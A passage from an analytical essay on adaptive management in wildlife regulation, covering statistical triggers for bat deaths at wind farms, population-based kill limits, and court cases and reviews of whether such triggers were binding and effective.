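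Many animals can die before the trigger fires. Dalthorp and Huso give the example of a farm with four permitted deaths a year, a *g* of 0.08 and a more sensitive α′ of 0.05. If the farm kills at three times the permitted rate, there is a 10 percent chance that 39 or more animals will die in three years without the trigger firing. The permit allows 12 deaths over that period.

A cautious cumulative trigger leads to the opposite error. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.2 kept deaths within the permitted total at roughly 80 percent of farms, even when death rates exceeded the permitted level. But farms at or below the permitted rate also reached the trigger sooner, by about eight years on average in many of the simulations. Those companies had to stop all further deaths, at considerable cost in lost operation, although most would never have exceeded their limits.

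A simple calculation shows what each choice implies about these costs. Let *p* be the probability that a farm is over its limit, *F* the cost of restricting a farm that is not, and *H* the cost of failing to restrict one that is. Restricting the farm has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

The cumulative trigger fires when *p* is greater than α. Setting α at 0.5 gives the two errors equal weight, and setting it at 0.1 gives missed harm nine times the weight of a needless restriction. The rate trigger with α′ at 0.01 fires only when *p* is above 0.99, which makes sense for a single decision only if a needless restriction is 99 times as bad as missed harm. Yearly testing softens this, since a farm that doesn't set off the trigger one year is tested again the next. Still, few regulators would defend that ratio for an endangered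 species if asked directly.

Better monitoring reduces both errors. Dalthorp and Huso simulated wind farms that were allowed to kill one animal every two years and killed one every four. With α at 0.5 and a *g* of 0.08 after the third year, the cumulative trigger fired at about half of these farms within 30 years, although they were well within their limits. With a *g* of 0.3, it fired at fewer than one in ten. A company confident that its turbines kill few animals therefore has a reason to pay for more searches.

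The timing of searches also affects when the trigger fires. For eagles, Dalthorp and Huso compared light monitoring every year, at a *g* of 0.3, with intensive monitoring one year in five, at 0.8, and none in between. When α was 0.2, the trigger nearly always fired earlier at the farms with gaps, because nobody knew what had happened in the years without monitoring. In the most extreme case, yearly monitoring delayed the trigger by more than 20 years on average.

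Another approach is to measure something more common than deaths. Peterson and colleagues mounted ultrasonic detectors on turbines at the two Missouri farms and measured "acoustic exposure", meaning bat calls recorded while the blades were turning. Exposure closely tracked the estimated number of deaths. It also showed the effect of an increase of only 0.5 meters per second in the wind speed at which turbines start, which carcass searches usually can't detect. The results came every two weeks.

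But acoustic exposure is a proxy for deaths. The detectors pick up bats within about 30 meters, including some that never fly near the blades. Detectors also fail, and in the Missouri study 16 of them worked for less than half the time they were in place. A company could use acoustic exposure for an early yellow trigger, but it would still need carcass searches to estimate how many bats it had killed.

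### Where the permitted number comes from

All this arithmetic takes the permitted number as given. Dalthorp and Huso leave the question of how to set it outside their report. One answer comes from fisheries, where the biologist Paul Wade introduced **potential biological removal** in 1998 to limit accidental deaths of marine mammals. The formula is

PBR = *N*<sub>min</sub> × ½*R*<sub>max</sub> × *F*<sub>r</sub>.

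Here *N*<sub>min</sub> is a cautious estimate of the population and *R*<sub>max</sub> is its maximum yearly growth rate. Half of *R*<sub>max</sub> is the growth rate that the simplest model of crowding predicts for a population at half the number its habitat can support. The recovery factor, *F*<sub>r</sub>, is between 0 and 1 and reduces the limit for species in trouble.

In *A global decision framework for reducing bat fatalities at wind energy facilities*, Frick, Whitby and colleagues (2026) adapt the formula to bats, whose populations are mostly unknown. They assume that 90 percent of adult bats survive each year and that bats first breed at an average age of one and a half, which gives a maximum growth rate of about 24 percent. Where no local count exists, they use densities measured for the common pipistrelle, 5.5 and 18 bats per square kilometer, as low and high estimates. They then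 double the numbers because the area of a wind farm may not match the area its bats use.

Suppose the forty turbines on the ridge are spread over 50 square kilometers. The low estimate is 50 × 2 × 5.5 = 550 bats and the high one is 50 × 2 × 18 = 1,800. Treating these as a 95 percent range, the formula takes a midpoint of 995 and lowers it to about 767 to allow for the uncertainty. Half the maximum growth rate is 12 percent, and 12 percent of 767 is 92. Frick and colleagues choose the recovery factor from the species' status on the Red List, an international ranking of extinction risk:

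| Red List status | Recovery factor | Deaths allowed per year at this farm |
|---|---|---|
| Least concern | 0.5 | 46 |
| Near threatened | 0.3 | 28 |
| Data deficient | 0.2 | 18 |
| Vulnerable | 0.1 | 9 |
| Endangered or critically endangered | 0 | 0 |

For endangered species, a limit of zero is interpreted as fewer than one death a year over three years of monitoring. For other species, a company can compare the three-year average of estimated deaths with the limit, so that one unusual year does not lead to more curtailment. Every three years, the company or a qualified third party reviews the information used to set the limit.

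The limit is only as accurate as the borrowed density. If the species on the ridge is one-tenth as common as the pipistrelle, the limit is ten times too high. Critics of using the formula at wind farms also object that Wade designed it for whole populations and meant it to be adjusted regularly. Ten farms along one migration route could each stay within their limits and together kill far more bats than the population can replace. Frick and colleagues accept that the formula should apply to a whole population, but point out that no regulator can currently enforce a limit at that scale. They argue that a rough limit for each farm is better than the usual practice of having none. That is a good reason to adopt such limits quickly, but a farm that meets its limit may still be doing harm.

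The law also sets a standard, but often not a number. According to Nie and Schultz, US law allows an incidental take permit only if the deaths will not "appreciably" reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild, and the applicant must reduce and offset the deaths as far as practicable. Biologists who agree on every fact about a population could still disagree about what is appreciable. When Montana and Idaho based the triggers in their wolf plans on a federal recovery target of 300 wolves, opponents argued for 2,000 to 5,000.

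If the trigger is a percentage decline, the baseline can matter as much as the percentage. At the Pinedale gas field, the Bureau of Land Management measured the 15 percent fall in mule deer from 2006, six years after drilling intensified. A conservation group, the Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership, accused the bureau of choosing that year to avoid counting the large losses since 2000.

Federal agencies instead set triggers for salmon in the Columbia River basin from each population's historical records. An early warning came when the four-year average number of adult fish fell to a level that the records suggested had less than a 20 percent chance of occurring, and a stronger trigger came at 10 percent. The agencies could therefore identify unusual declines without knowing how many fish a population needs. Oregon objected that this method aimed only to avoid disaster, and wanted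 triggers based on the larger numbers needed for recovery.

People make the final choice of limit from a range narrowed by science. Dalthorp and Huso explain that, for wind farms, industry and government representatives negotiate the permitted rate and the values of α and α′, then write them into the permit. In the simulated run above, the choice of α determined whether the company could operate freely for 10 years or 26.

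### Who bears the burden of uncertainty at Plum Creek

A stream temperature trigger in a logging company's fish conservation plan shows what can be at stake in such a negotiation. In 2000 federal agencies gave the Plum Creek Timber Company a 30-year incidental take permit, which allowed its operations to incidentally harm native trout and related fish on about 1.6 million acres in Montana, Idaho and Washington. Plum Creek said the plan would conserve fish while giving its business "certainty and predictability". The plan monitored the fish's habitat as a proxy for their health. Trout Unlimited (2000), a conservation group, complained that the proposal did not estimate how many fish the company's logging would harm, with or without the plan.

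Logging can warm a stream by removing the trees that shade it, and these fish need cold water. Nie and Schultz describe the trigger as a statistically significant increase of 1.0 °C in the highest weekly average temperature, pooled across all the measured sites, with α at 0.1. The plan accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm when there had been no warming, rather than the usual 5%. Even so, the company didn't have to respond until someone had demonstrated the warming.

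Suppose the trigger requires a measured rise of at least 1.0 °C that is also significantly above zero. A measured rise of 0.4 °C with a standard error of 0.5 °C would not set it off. Now suppose the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must show with 90 percent confidence that the rise was less than 1.0 °C. The upper limit from the same data would be 0.4 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 1.04 °C, so the company would have to act.

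The burden of proof also affects how much a company gains from good measurements. Under the first rule, noisy data protect the company, since a measured rise of 1.2 °C with a standard error of 1.0 °C would not count because it is not significant. Under the reversed rule, noisy data count against the company. If Plum Creek halved the standard error in the first example to 0.25 °C, the upper limit would fall to 0.72 °C and the company could continue without new restrictions.

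Pooling the sites can also hide serious damage in a few of them. If 4 of 20 streams warm by 3 °C and the rest stay the same, the average rise is only 0.6 °C. Pooling makes sense for detecting a small change that affects every stream.

Nie and Schultz report that the Pacific Rivers Council, another conservation group, objected to the whole approach, complaining that the plan started from the hypothesis that no harm was occurring. The council argued that scientists would have to find a trend in a noisy, complicated system with few samples before the company had to consider remedies. It added that fish and habitat respond slowly to logging and that many of the worst changes are irreversible. Nie and Schultz also report that Trout Unlimited wanted more sensitive triggers, defined more quantitatively.

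Plum Creek had a reasonable concern that a trigger without a statistical test could impose costs on it for the weather, since a hot summer warms streams whether or not anyone cuts trees nearby. But the plan had a further safeguard against this. *Ten Year Review of Implementation and Effectiveness of Plum Creek Timber Company*, by Sugden, Bodurtha and colleagues, explains that a crossed trigger led first to an evaluation of its biological relevance and causes, and to a revision of the plan only "as warranted". Because the evaluation came first, a more sensitive trigger would have led to little more than an investigation, yet the plan required strong evidence before an investigation could begin.

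The parties to a permit can divide the burden between them. Dalthorp and Huso note that when *g* is uncertain, a cumulative trigger with α below 0.5 tends to fire earlier, while the rate trigger becomes less sensitive. Measuring *g* poorly therefore helps a company under the rate trigger but hurts it under the cumulative one. The reversion trigger, with α<sub>r</sub> set low, also puts the burden on the company, which has to show that deaths are rare before it can lift a restriction.

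## What happens when a trigger is crossed?

Under Plum Creek's plan, crossing a temperature trigger led first to an evaluation and then possibly to a change in logging. Other triggers stop machinery, let an agency choose a remedy from a list, or just start a round of planning. The response can matter more than the threshold, because a sensitive trigger that leads to a meeting may save fewer animals than a crude one that stops the turbines.

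### Ontario's curtailment rule

The Canadian province of Ontario had one of the plainest rules. The Ontario Ministry of Natural Resources' *Bats and Bat Habitats* (2011) required all but the smallest wind farms to search for dead bats during their first three years. Searchers visited turbines twice a week from May through October. They checked every turbine at farms with ten or fewer, and at least 30 percent of them (with a minimum of ten) at larger farms. If the estimated deaths for a year averaged more than 10 bats per turbine, the company had to:

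1. Raise the cut-in speed, the wind speed at which turbines start generating, to 5.5 meters per second, or turn the blades edge-on to the wind below that speed.
2. Do this at every turbine from sunset to sunrise, from July 15 to September 30, for the rest of the project's life.
3. Monitor deaths for three more years.
4. Work out further measures with the ministry if deaths stayed above 10.

Curtailment protects bats because they are less likely to collide with blades that are still or turning slowly, as Squires (2021) explains.

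The ministry based its threshold of 10 on deaths reported at existing wind farms, which ranged from 4 to 14 bats per turbine per year in Ontario and from less than 1 to more than 50 across North America. The threshold therefore reflects what was normal in the industry, not what bat populations can withstand. At the hypothetical farm of forty turbines, it would allow 400 deaths a year across all species, whereas the population formula described earlier allowed 46 a year for one common species.

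With a fixed threshold, a small difference in the count can also have large consequences. Searchers at the hypothetical farm would check 12 of the 40 turbines. If they find 30 percent of the bats that die there, 36 carcasses give an estimate of exactly 10 deaths per turbine (36 / 0.3 / 12), and the company carries on as before. A 37th carcass commits it to curtailment for decades. The rule had no reversion trigger, so a company couldn't use later evidence to get the curtailment lifted.

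Curtailment reliably reduces deaths, but by varying amounts. In North American studies, a cut-in speed of 5.0 meters per second prevented an average of 62 percent of bat deaths, and the likely range for a single farm in a single year was 33 to 79 percent. The ministry put the share of deaths that occur from mid-July through September at about 90 percent. Multiplying the two gives the yearly deaths per turbine that a farm could expect after curtailment:

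| Before curtailment | Weak result (33%) | Average result (62%) | Strong result (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 21.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

Ontario's higher cut-in speed should do somewhat better, but a farm that starts far above the threshold may still need the fourth step, for which the ministry set no specific measures in advance.

The rule's effect across the province is less clear. The North American Society for Bat Research (NASBR) published an estimate of 24.5 deaths per turbine in Ontario, or about 65,000 a year. That average is more than twice the threshold, but it comes from applying death rates in a 2016 study to a later count of turbines, so it can't be used to measure the effect of curtailment. In *How Effective are Mitigation Measures in Ontario at Reducing Bat Mortality?*, Zimmerling judged that nobody had adequately assessed the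 effectiveness of such measures in most of Canada.

Some companies looked for cheaper ways to stay below the threshold. In *Comparison of Operational Curtailment Strategies for Reducing Bat Mortality at Wind Facilities*, Forcey, Hooton and Sutter found no significant difference in 2015 bat deaths between turbines with cut-in speeds of 4.0 and 4.5 meters per second. They concluded that the lower speed would produce more electricity and keep deaths below 10 per turbine. But a small trial could easily have missed a real difference.

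Automatic curtailment can also interfere with learning. Natural Resource Solutions Inc.'s *Summerhaven Wind Energy Centre Renewable Energy Approval Modifications Document* (2015) proposed postponing any curtailment that the Summerhaven wind farm might need during a three-year study of bat activity, deaths and weather. The consultants argued that curtailment would skew the results. Their concern was reasonable, but the proposal would have delayed protection at every turbine for three years. Curtailing a random half of the turbines would have protected some bats and kept a comparison group.

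Ontario has since changed its rules, replacing its Endangered Species Act with a new Species Conservation Act in March 2026, according to the Environmental Registry of Ontario. Under the new Act, many companies whose activities would harm a protected species register the activity after qualified professionals have written a conservation plan (Environmental Registry of Ontario, *Proposed legislative and regulatory amendments to enable the Species Conservation Act, 2025*). The Ontario Ministry of Natural Resources' *Natural Heritage Assessment Guide for Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) refers companies to that Act for their duties toward bats and sets thresholds only for birds. These include 14 birds per turbine per year, 0.2 birds of prey (excluding vultures) per turbine per year, and any single search that finds 10 dead birds at one turbine or 33 at several.

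A company that crosses a bird threshold must act immediately and keep adding measures until deaths fall below it. It must also search more turbines until deaths have stayed below every threshold for three years in a row. The bird rule is stricter than the old bat rule, which specified one remedy and then sent the company back to the ministry. But it covers fewer farms, because the guide doesn't require a company to monitor bird deaths if it builds more than 120 meters from important bird and bat habitat, and without monitoring there is no count that could cross a threshold.

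### Shutdowns at the SeaGen turbine

Regulators can also loosen a response as evidence comes in. SeaGen was a tidal turbine installed in 2008 in the narrows of Strangford Lough, Northern Ireland, a protected area with harbor seals. Its license required the operator to stop the rotors whenever a marine mammal came within a set distance. Observers watched for animals at first, and the operator later relied on sonar. Monitoring found no major harm, and the regulator let the operator shorten the distance in stages, eventually to about 30 meters.

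This allowed the turbine to start under strict rules that nobody expected to be permanent. But because the rotors stopped when a seal came close, observers could not see whether seals would avoid moving blades at short range. The monitoring could show that SeaGen was safe with shutdowns, but much less about whether it would be safe without them. Each small reduction in the shutdown distance tested this while keeping a margin of safety.

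### A list of remedies at Pinedale

Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, describe the plan that the Bureau of Land Management adopted in 2008 for the Pinedale gas field. The plan's mule deer trigger was a 15 percent decline, in a single year or cumulatively, measured against a reference area. If the trigger was crossed, the bureau could choose from responses that included lease buyouts, habitat work, voluntary lease suspensions, and payments for land and conservation easements elsewhere. The three largest operators, Ultra, Shell and Questar, put $36 million into a fund for monitoring and mitigation.

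The bureau said the plan would address harm before it became severe or irreversible. By 2010, research indicated that the herd had fallen to less than half its estimated 2001 size. The decline far exceeded the trigger, although part of it predated the 2008 plan. When Schultz and Nie wrote, observers were still waiting to see how the bureau would respond, and some saw its decision as a test of adaptive management.

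The Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership argued in court that the plan left the important decisions to industry. The companies had developed the list of triggers and responses, and the group believed drilling would change only if every other option had failed and the companies agreed. A federal court upheld the plan in 2010, ruling that the bureau had discussed mitigation well enough to satisfy NEPA, which does not by itself require agencies to carry out mitigation.

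Later research suggests why the choice of remedy mattered. The biologist Hall Sawyer and his colleagues reported in 2017 that the herd had declined by 36 percent over 15 years of gas development, even though companies had drilled several wells from each pad and piped liquids out to reduce truck traffic, and hunters were taking 45 percent fewer deer. The deer stayed about a kilometer farther from well pads than they had before development and showed no sign of getting used to them. If the deer avoid the wells themselves, improving habitat elsewhere may help them but doesn't remove the cause.

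How the herd was defined could also have kept the trigger from firing. Some groups complained that the bureau's analysis combined the Pinedale deer with a larger herd across Sublette County. Like pooling Plum Creek's streams, this could hide a severe local loss. If half of 3,000 deer near the wells disappeared while 27,000 elsewhere were unaffected, the combined herd would shrink by only 5 percent.

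Pinedale also had a green trigger, which gave the companies a stronger reason to act than the deer trigger did, since under the deer trigger a company could lose by acting quickly. The bureau closed some leased areas to drilling for at least five years and would consider opening them once the companies had restored a comparable area in the core of the field to working habitat. Conservationists generally favored this approach, but some in the petroleum industry objected that suspending a lease until monitoring showed good results would violate rights the company had already bought.

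### More planning on the Columbia River

Dams on the Columbia River threaten 13 protected groups of salmon and steelhead trout. Federal fisheries scientists must issue a biological opinion, a formal judgment on whether running the dams would jeopardize a protected species. Courts had rejected several of these opinions, so in 2009 the agencies added the early warnings and decline triggers described in the previous section to try to keep the latest one from being rejected too.

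If a decline trigger was crossed, the agencies would take "rapid response actions" in four areas: operating the dams differently, controlling predators, restricting fishing and using hatcheries as a safety net. Longer-term measures could follow. The states of Washington, Idaho and Montana supported the plan, arguing that its habitat measures had measurable goals and a definite schedule.

Oregon and several conservation groups sued. The groups said the listed responses were only possibilities. They wanted a survival standard for each population, a date for meeting it, and a specific action if the population missed it. Oregon argued that a crossed trigger would lead to plans and studies rather than direct help for salmon, and that any real help would arrive too late.

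In 2011 Judge James Redden rejected the opinion. He objected mainly that the agencies had not identified specific and verifiable measures for the years after 2013, so they had no sound basis for concluding that the dams would not jeopardize the fish. He accepted that an agency could list its actions and modify them as conditions changed, but wrote that it could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future."

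Redden's ruling went further than the Pinedale ruling because the two courts applied different laws. NEPA mainly governs how an agency studies and explains a decision. The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from jeopardizing a protected species, so an agency that relies on future remedies to meet that standard must show that the remedies will happen.

### What makes a trigger binding

The usual test comes from *Center for Biological Diversity v. Rumsfeld*, a 2002 case about groundwater near Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona. The Fish and Wildlife Service had drafted specific water-saving requirements. The Army replied that it lacked the authority to carry them out, and the final version instead gave the Army three years to develop a regional plan with its neighbors. The court called these measures "merely suggestions" because they set no targets or dates for reducing water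 use. It also objected that the Army planned to monitor which projects had gone ahead rather than the flow of water.

As Schultz and Nie recount, a later court summarized the test. Mitigation measures must:

- be reasonably specific;
- be certain to occur;
- be feasible;
- have deadlines or other enforceable obligations; and
- address the threat well enough to meet the law's standard for protecting the species.

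The hypothetical wind company would fail the test if it promised to "consult on further measures." It could pass by promising to stop all forty turbines below a stated wind speed, starting within 30 days of an estimate above the yellow light, if this would protect the bats and the regulator could enforce it.

Two cases about water projects in California show the difference. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), the plan for the delta smelt, a small protected fish, had clear triggers, including the previous year's fish count and the estimated length of the spawning season. But when a trigger was crossed, a working group would decide whether to meet and whether to recommend anything, and a separate management team would then decide whether to act. The judge found this too uncertain to support the conclusion that the smelt were safe.

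The next year, in *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez*, the same judge accepted the process for managing salmon and related fish affected by the same projects. One requirement was to keep part of a river at or below 56 °F (about 13 °C). If the water was too warm, the operators had to look for another way to comply and had to reopen consultation with the fisheries agency before making that year's decisions about water deliveries. These duties were enforceable because they were conditions of the projects' permission to harm fish incidentally.

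The salmon process did not fix a remedy in advance either. It could still lead to discussion, but the operators couldn't allocate water until the discussion had taken place. Delay therefore held up a decision they needed, whereas in the smelt process it had no downside for them. An AI trigger could similarly require a developer to complete a review before it expands access to a model.

The meaning of a threshold also has to be clear. In Yellowstone National Park, noise and air pollution from snowmobiles crossed the Park Service's thresholds several times. The agency then argued that the thresholds were only warnings and that the effects were still acceptable. It lost in court in 2008 because it had never explained what effects would be unacceptable. Schultz and Nie suggest setting both yellow and red thresholds in advance, so that an agency can't decide afterward which kind it crossed.

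A trigger can also be clear and compulsory yet require nothing new. Plum Creek promised to fence all its severely damaged stream banks by the ninth year of its plan. If it had fenced less than half by the sixth year, it had to speed up and finish by the ninth, as it had already promised.

Promises to monitor are even harder to enforce. The Bureau of Land Management wrote in a land-use plan that off-road driving in one area would be "monitored and closed if warranted". In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not a binding commitment, because such plans generally state priorities. Courts are also reluctant to judge whether an agency that has done some monitoring has done enough. They are more willing to intervene when the agency must monitor before it can do something else, such as sell timber or renew a grazing lease.

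The Northwest Forest Plan, which has governed federal forests in Washington, Oregon and northern California since 1994, shows that a binding trigger of this kind can save a species' habitat but also creates opponents with a reason to remove it. For some of the roughly 400 species covered by the plan's survey rules, agencies had to search a site before disturbing the ground and protect any they found. Jack Ward Thomas, who led the team that designed the original plan, later said that agencies usually just dropped a proposed timber sale when they found a sensitive species. The searches took more time and money than expected, and timber sales fell well short of the forecast. Two presidential administrations then tried to change the rules.

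### Who pays and who counts

Agencies often cut monitoring first when money is short, so its funding has to be secure before the project starts. Monitoring under the Northwest Forest Plan cost more than $50 million in its first ten years. The judge who upheld the plan warned that the agencies would have to reconsider it if they stopped monitoring for any reason, including lack of money.

A shortage of money can be especially harmful when an agency must have data before it can act. In 2006 the Bureau of Land Management adopted rules that barred it from correcting a rancher's grazing practices until monitoring showed that a change was needed. But the bureau didn't have the staff or funds for even minimal monitoring, which made new restrictions on ranchers less likely.

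One solution is to collect the money in advance, as the Pinedale fund did. The Endangered Species Act requires applicants for an incidental take permit to ensure adequate funding for their conservation plan. A 1999 review found that 98 percent of such plans named a source of money for mitigation, but only 77 percent had significant funds set aside at the start. The US Army has a stricter rule for its own projects, which may not begin until the required mitigation is fully funded or the Army has analyzed the effects of lacking that funding.

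A company that pays for monitoring can gain influence over the results. At Pinedale, the gas companies helped develop the monitoring plans and write the contracts. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, questioned the sample sizes and study boundaries, and others accused the industry of trying to shape the science. Government monitoring can also be biased. The legal scholar Holly Doremus observed that officials tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already prefer to do.

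Schultz and Nie recommend a board with members from several parties to oversee the monitoring, so that neither the company nor the agency controls it alone. The committee at San Onofre, with one member each from the regulator, the company and its opponents, came close to this. Ontario's 2026 guide instead sets minimum rules for the timing and extent of bird searches and leaves the rest of the design to a "qualified person". Requiring qualifications protects against incompetence, but the person still has a conflict of interest when the company chooses and pays them. Nie and Schultz also recommend deciding at the outset who will interpret the results, which is easy to overlook when the parties are arguing over who will collect them.

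### The promise of "no surprises"

Companies want to know the most that crossing a trigger can cost them. A timber company or wind farm developer invests for decades, and an open-ended duty to respond to new evidence could make the investment unprofitable after the money is spent. Regulators have a reason to offer certainty, because much habitat is on private land and the promise of stable rules encourages owners to accept conservation duties in exchange for a permit.

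US wildlife agencies therefore give holders of incidental take permits a "no surprises" assurance. It divides future events into two groups:

- **Changed circumstances** are events that the parties can reasonably anticipate, such as fires in a fire-prone forest or the listing of another species as endangered. The plan sets out what the company must do if they occur.
- **Unforeseen circumstances** are events that the parties could not reasonably have anticipated. The agencies' example is the eruption of Mount St. Helens. If one occurs, the government will not demand more land, water or money, or impose further restrictions, unless the company consents.

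The parties negotiate which events belong in which group, and the result can decide who bears a large loss. For example, a wind company might have received a 30-year permit in 2005 to kill 50 bats a year, before white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, reached North America and killed huge numbers of bats. Fifty deaths a year that a healthy population could withstand might endanger the survivors. If the permit listed a new disease among the changed circumstances, the company would have to carry out the agreed response, perhaps more curtailment. If it didn't, the government would generally need the company's consent to require more.

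Critics argue that this defeats the purpose of adaptive management, which should let managers respond to changes as they happen. The agencies answer that a plan does not have to cover every remote possibility, and that monitoring and adaptive management belong in these plans especially where biological data are poor. Their answer is reasonable for small gaps in knowledge about a familiar risk, but much weaker for a new technology, because the parties have little experience with which to judge what events are foreseeable.

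A company's certainty also depends on whether the plan can change in its favor. Plum Creek called adaptive management a "two-way street" because new evidence could justify either relaxing or tightening its duties. SeaGen's operator benefited from such a relaxation. Under Ontario's bat rule, however, curtailment lasted for the life of the project regardless of later evidence.

Wind companies in Ontario have asked for both certainty and flexibility. EDPR NA, a wind operator, wanted a clear framework, a chance to review draft rules before they took effect, and freedom to choose the most efficient way to protect bats. The Canadian Renewable Energy Association (CanREA) proposed letting each farm develop its own strategy, such as changing cut-in speeds, curtailing turbines only when bats are likely to be nearby, or using devices that keep bats away. The industry also considers the burden on wind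 power disproportionate. A review for the Canadian Wind Energy Association described wind farms as a smaller threat to bat populations than disease, habitat loss and other causes.

A population already weakened by disease can withstand fewer additional losses, so comparing wind farms with other threats doesn't settle how many deaths a wind farm should be allowed. The request for flexibility is easier to accept. A regulator could set a limit on deaths and a deadline for getting below it, and let the company choose the method. If that method failed, a standard curtailment rule would apply automatically. The company would know its maximum obligation in advance, and could save money by finding a better method only if it kept counting dead bats well enough to prove that the method worked.

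## How well has adaptive management worked, and when does it suit?

An agency can write clear triggers, secure funding and still never carry out its plan. Reviews of what agencies and scientists did after announcing adaptive management are mostly discouraging, although the reviews measure different things.

### What the reviews counted

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, made the most systematic count. In October 2011 they searched a database of scientific articles for the term and narrowed the results in stages:

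| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Articles mentioning adaptive management, in any field | 6,962 |
| Articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasized the term | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared their results with an underlying model | 13 |

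They then checked the remaining 13 projects against six steps: setting goals with the people affected, specifying at least two options, planning a rigorous way to interpret the results, acting, monitoring regularly, and adjusting in response. Only four met all six: US waterfowl hunting, the return of the hihi, a rare bird, to a New Zealand island, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and British schemes for protecting wildlife on farms. Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less.

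Westgate and colleagues report the result as less than 5 percent, or 61 of 1,336 articles. That is not a success rate, because many of the other articles discussed theory or methods rather than a project. The 13 of 54 projects, or 24 percent, are a fairer measure, but they show only how people ran the projects, not whether wildlife benefited. The search also missed reports published outside scientific journals, and it found no fisheries projects, although much of the early work on the method concerned fisheries. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up, so either many projects had started recently or many never got past planning.

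Carl Walters, one of the method's founders, reached a harsher verdict in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007). By then people had tried to apply adaptive management in more than 100 cases, from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He counted most of them as failures because nobody ran a management experiment. By this strict standard, a wind farm that curtailed its turbines on schedule and saved thousands of bats would also fail, because adaptive mitigation involves no experiment.

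In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl (2016) analyzed every US federal court opinion on adaptive management published by the start of 2015. Judges were most critical of plans that lacked clear objectives and processes, monitoring thresholds, or defined actions for when a threshold was crossed. Fischman and Ruhl call this "AM-lite", the diluted practice mentioned earlier, and class it as a distinctive form of passive adaptive management. Agencies can learn from passive adaptive management without running experiments if managers revise their model as new data arrive, but AM-lite leaves out the steps needed for that learning.

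Courts review only the plans that somebody challenges, so their opinions can't show how common these gaps are. But the gaps are basic, since an agency doesn't need better science to write down an objective, a number and an action.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It was common in the 1980s. Surveys from 1994 onward showed a steep decline, and biologists kept recording the decline as the bats vanished from one part of the island after another. They never established the cause, though they suspected introduced snakes, rats and ants, among other things, and also considered disease.

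By early 2009 researchers believed that as few as 20 bats might be left, and they urged the government to capture some for breeding. The government sought expert advice and announced a rescue attempt in July. The team that went to the island in August found only one bat and failed to catch it. Nobody has recorded the species since August 26, 2009, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it extinct in 2017.

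The monitoring detected the decline 15 years before the bats died out. But nobody had agreed in advance how far the bats could decline before the government would have to start a captive colony, so after each survey the government could wait for the next one. If a population of 320 bats halves every two years, it falls to 20 in eight years. A trigger set at a 50 percent decline would be reached after two years, with 160 bats still alive to catch.

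Captive breeding might still have failed, but it didn't depend on knowing why the bats were dying, and further research into the cause took time the species didn't have.

### Waterfowl hunting in the United States

American officials must set duck hunting rules every year, whatever the state of the science, and since 1995 they have used these decisions to learn. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe the program as a rare example of sustained, structured learning. Johnson has co-written earlier studies of the program, so he knows it well but is not an independent judge. Westgate and colleagues, who are outsiders, also single it out and say it answered questions that no other approach could have.

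One old dispute is whether hunting adds to the ducks' natural deaths or mostly replaces deaths that would have happened anyway. Instead of settling the dispute first, managers keep several population models and give each a weight, which is the probability that it is the best of the set. Each model predicts next year's population. After the next survey, managers update the weights with Bayes' theorem:

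new weight = (old weight × likelihood) / (sum of the same product over all models).

The likelihood measures how well the model's prediction fits the survey.

Here is one update with invented numbers and only two models. Both start with a weight of 0.5. Under this year's rules, the "additive" model predicts 7 million ducks next spring and the "replacement" model predicts 8 million. Survey error and chance give each prediction a standard deviation of 1 million. The survey then counts 8 million. That matches the replacement model exactly, so its relative likelihood is 1. The count is one standard deviation away from the additive model's prediction, which gives a relative likelihood of *e*<sup>−½</sup>, or 0.61. The replacement model's new weight is

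(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.61) = 0.62,

and the additive model's weight falls to 0.38. If the models made the same predictions again, the combined forecast would rise from 7.5 million to about 7.6 million, which might justify slightly more generous hunting rules.

One year's evidence changes little, but it accumulates. If every later survey favored the replacement model as strongly, its weight would pass 0.95 after the sixth survey. If managers instead ran a significance test on each year's data separately, without using earlier years' data, they might never reach a firm result. The method also suits decisions that come up often, because evidence then builds up faster. If officials made the decision and counted the ducks only once every five years, six surveys would take 30 years.

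The program has also changed its goals. It first aimed to maximize the sustainable harvest, but managers came to see that hunters valued taking part in the hunt and enjoying it, which a larger harvest did not necessarily bring. They then reconsidered the objectives, the models and the choice of rules. They have made less progress in integrating harvest decisions with wetland conservation, which separate authorities run. Johnson and Pine report that a 2012 plan called for this and that working groups have met, but that no fundamental reorganization has followed.

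### Why the failures recur

The duck program and the pipistrelle surveys both produced usable data. The difference was that the duck managers faced a deadline every year, while officials responsible for the bat could put off a decision without breaking any rule.

More recent evidence also points to how people run these programs. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (2023), reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and sorted the obstacles those papers described. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73 percent arose within the management process, such as vague objectives, too little money or untrained staff. Another 14 percent came from laws and institutions, and 13 percent from the ecosystem itself. These shares reflect how often papers mentioned an obstacle, not how much damage it did.

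Cost is one of the most persistent problems. Walters blamed many failures on a lack of resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need. A long program also has to survive budget cuts, policy changes, fires, floods and the departure of its supporters. Westgate and colleagues recommend attaching the experiment to work that is going ahead anyway. In one Australian project, scientists built a replicated comparison of logging methods around timber harvests already under way, which kept the extra cost down.

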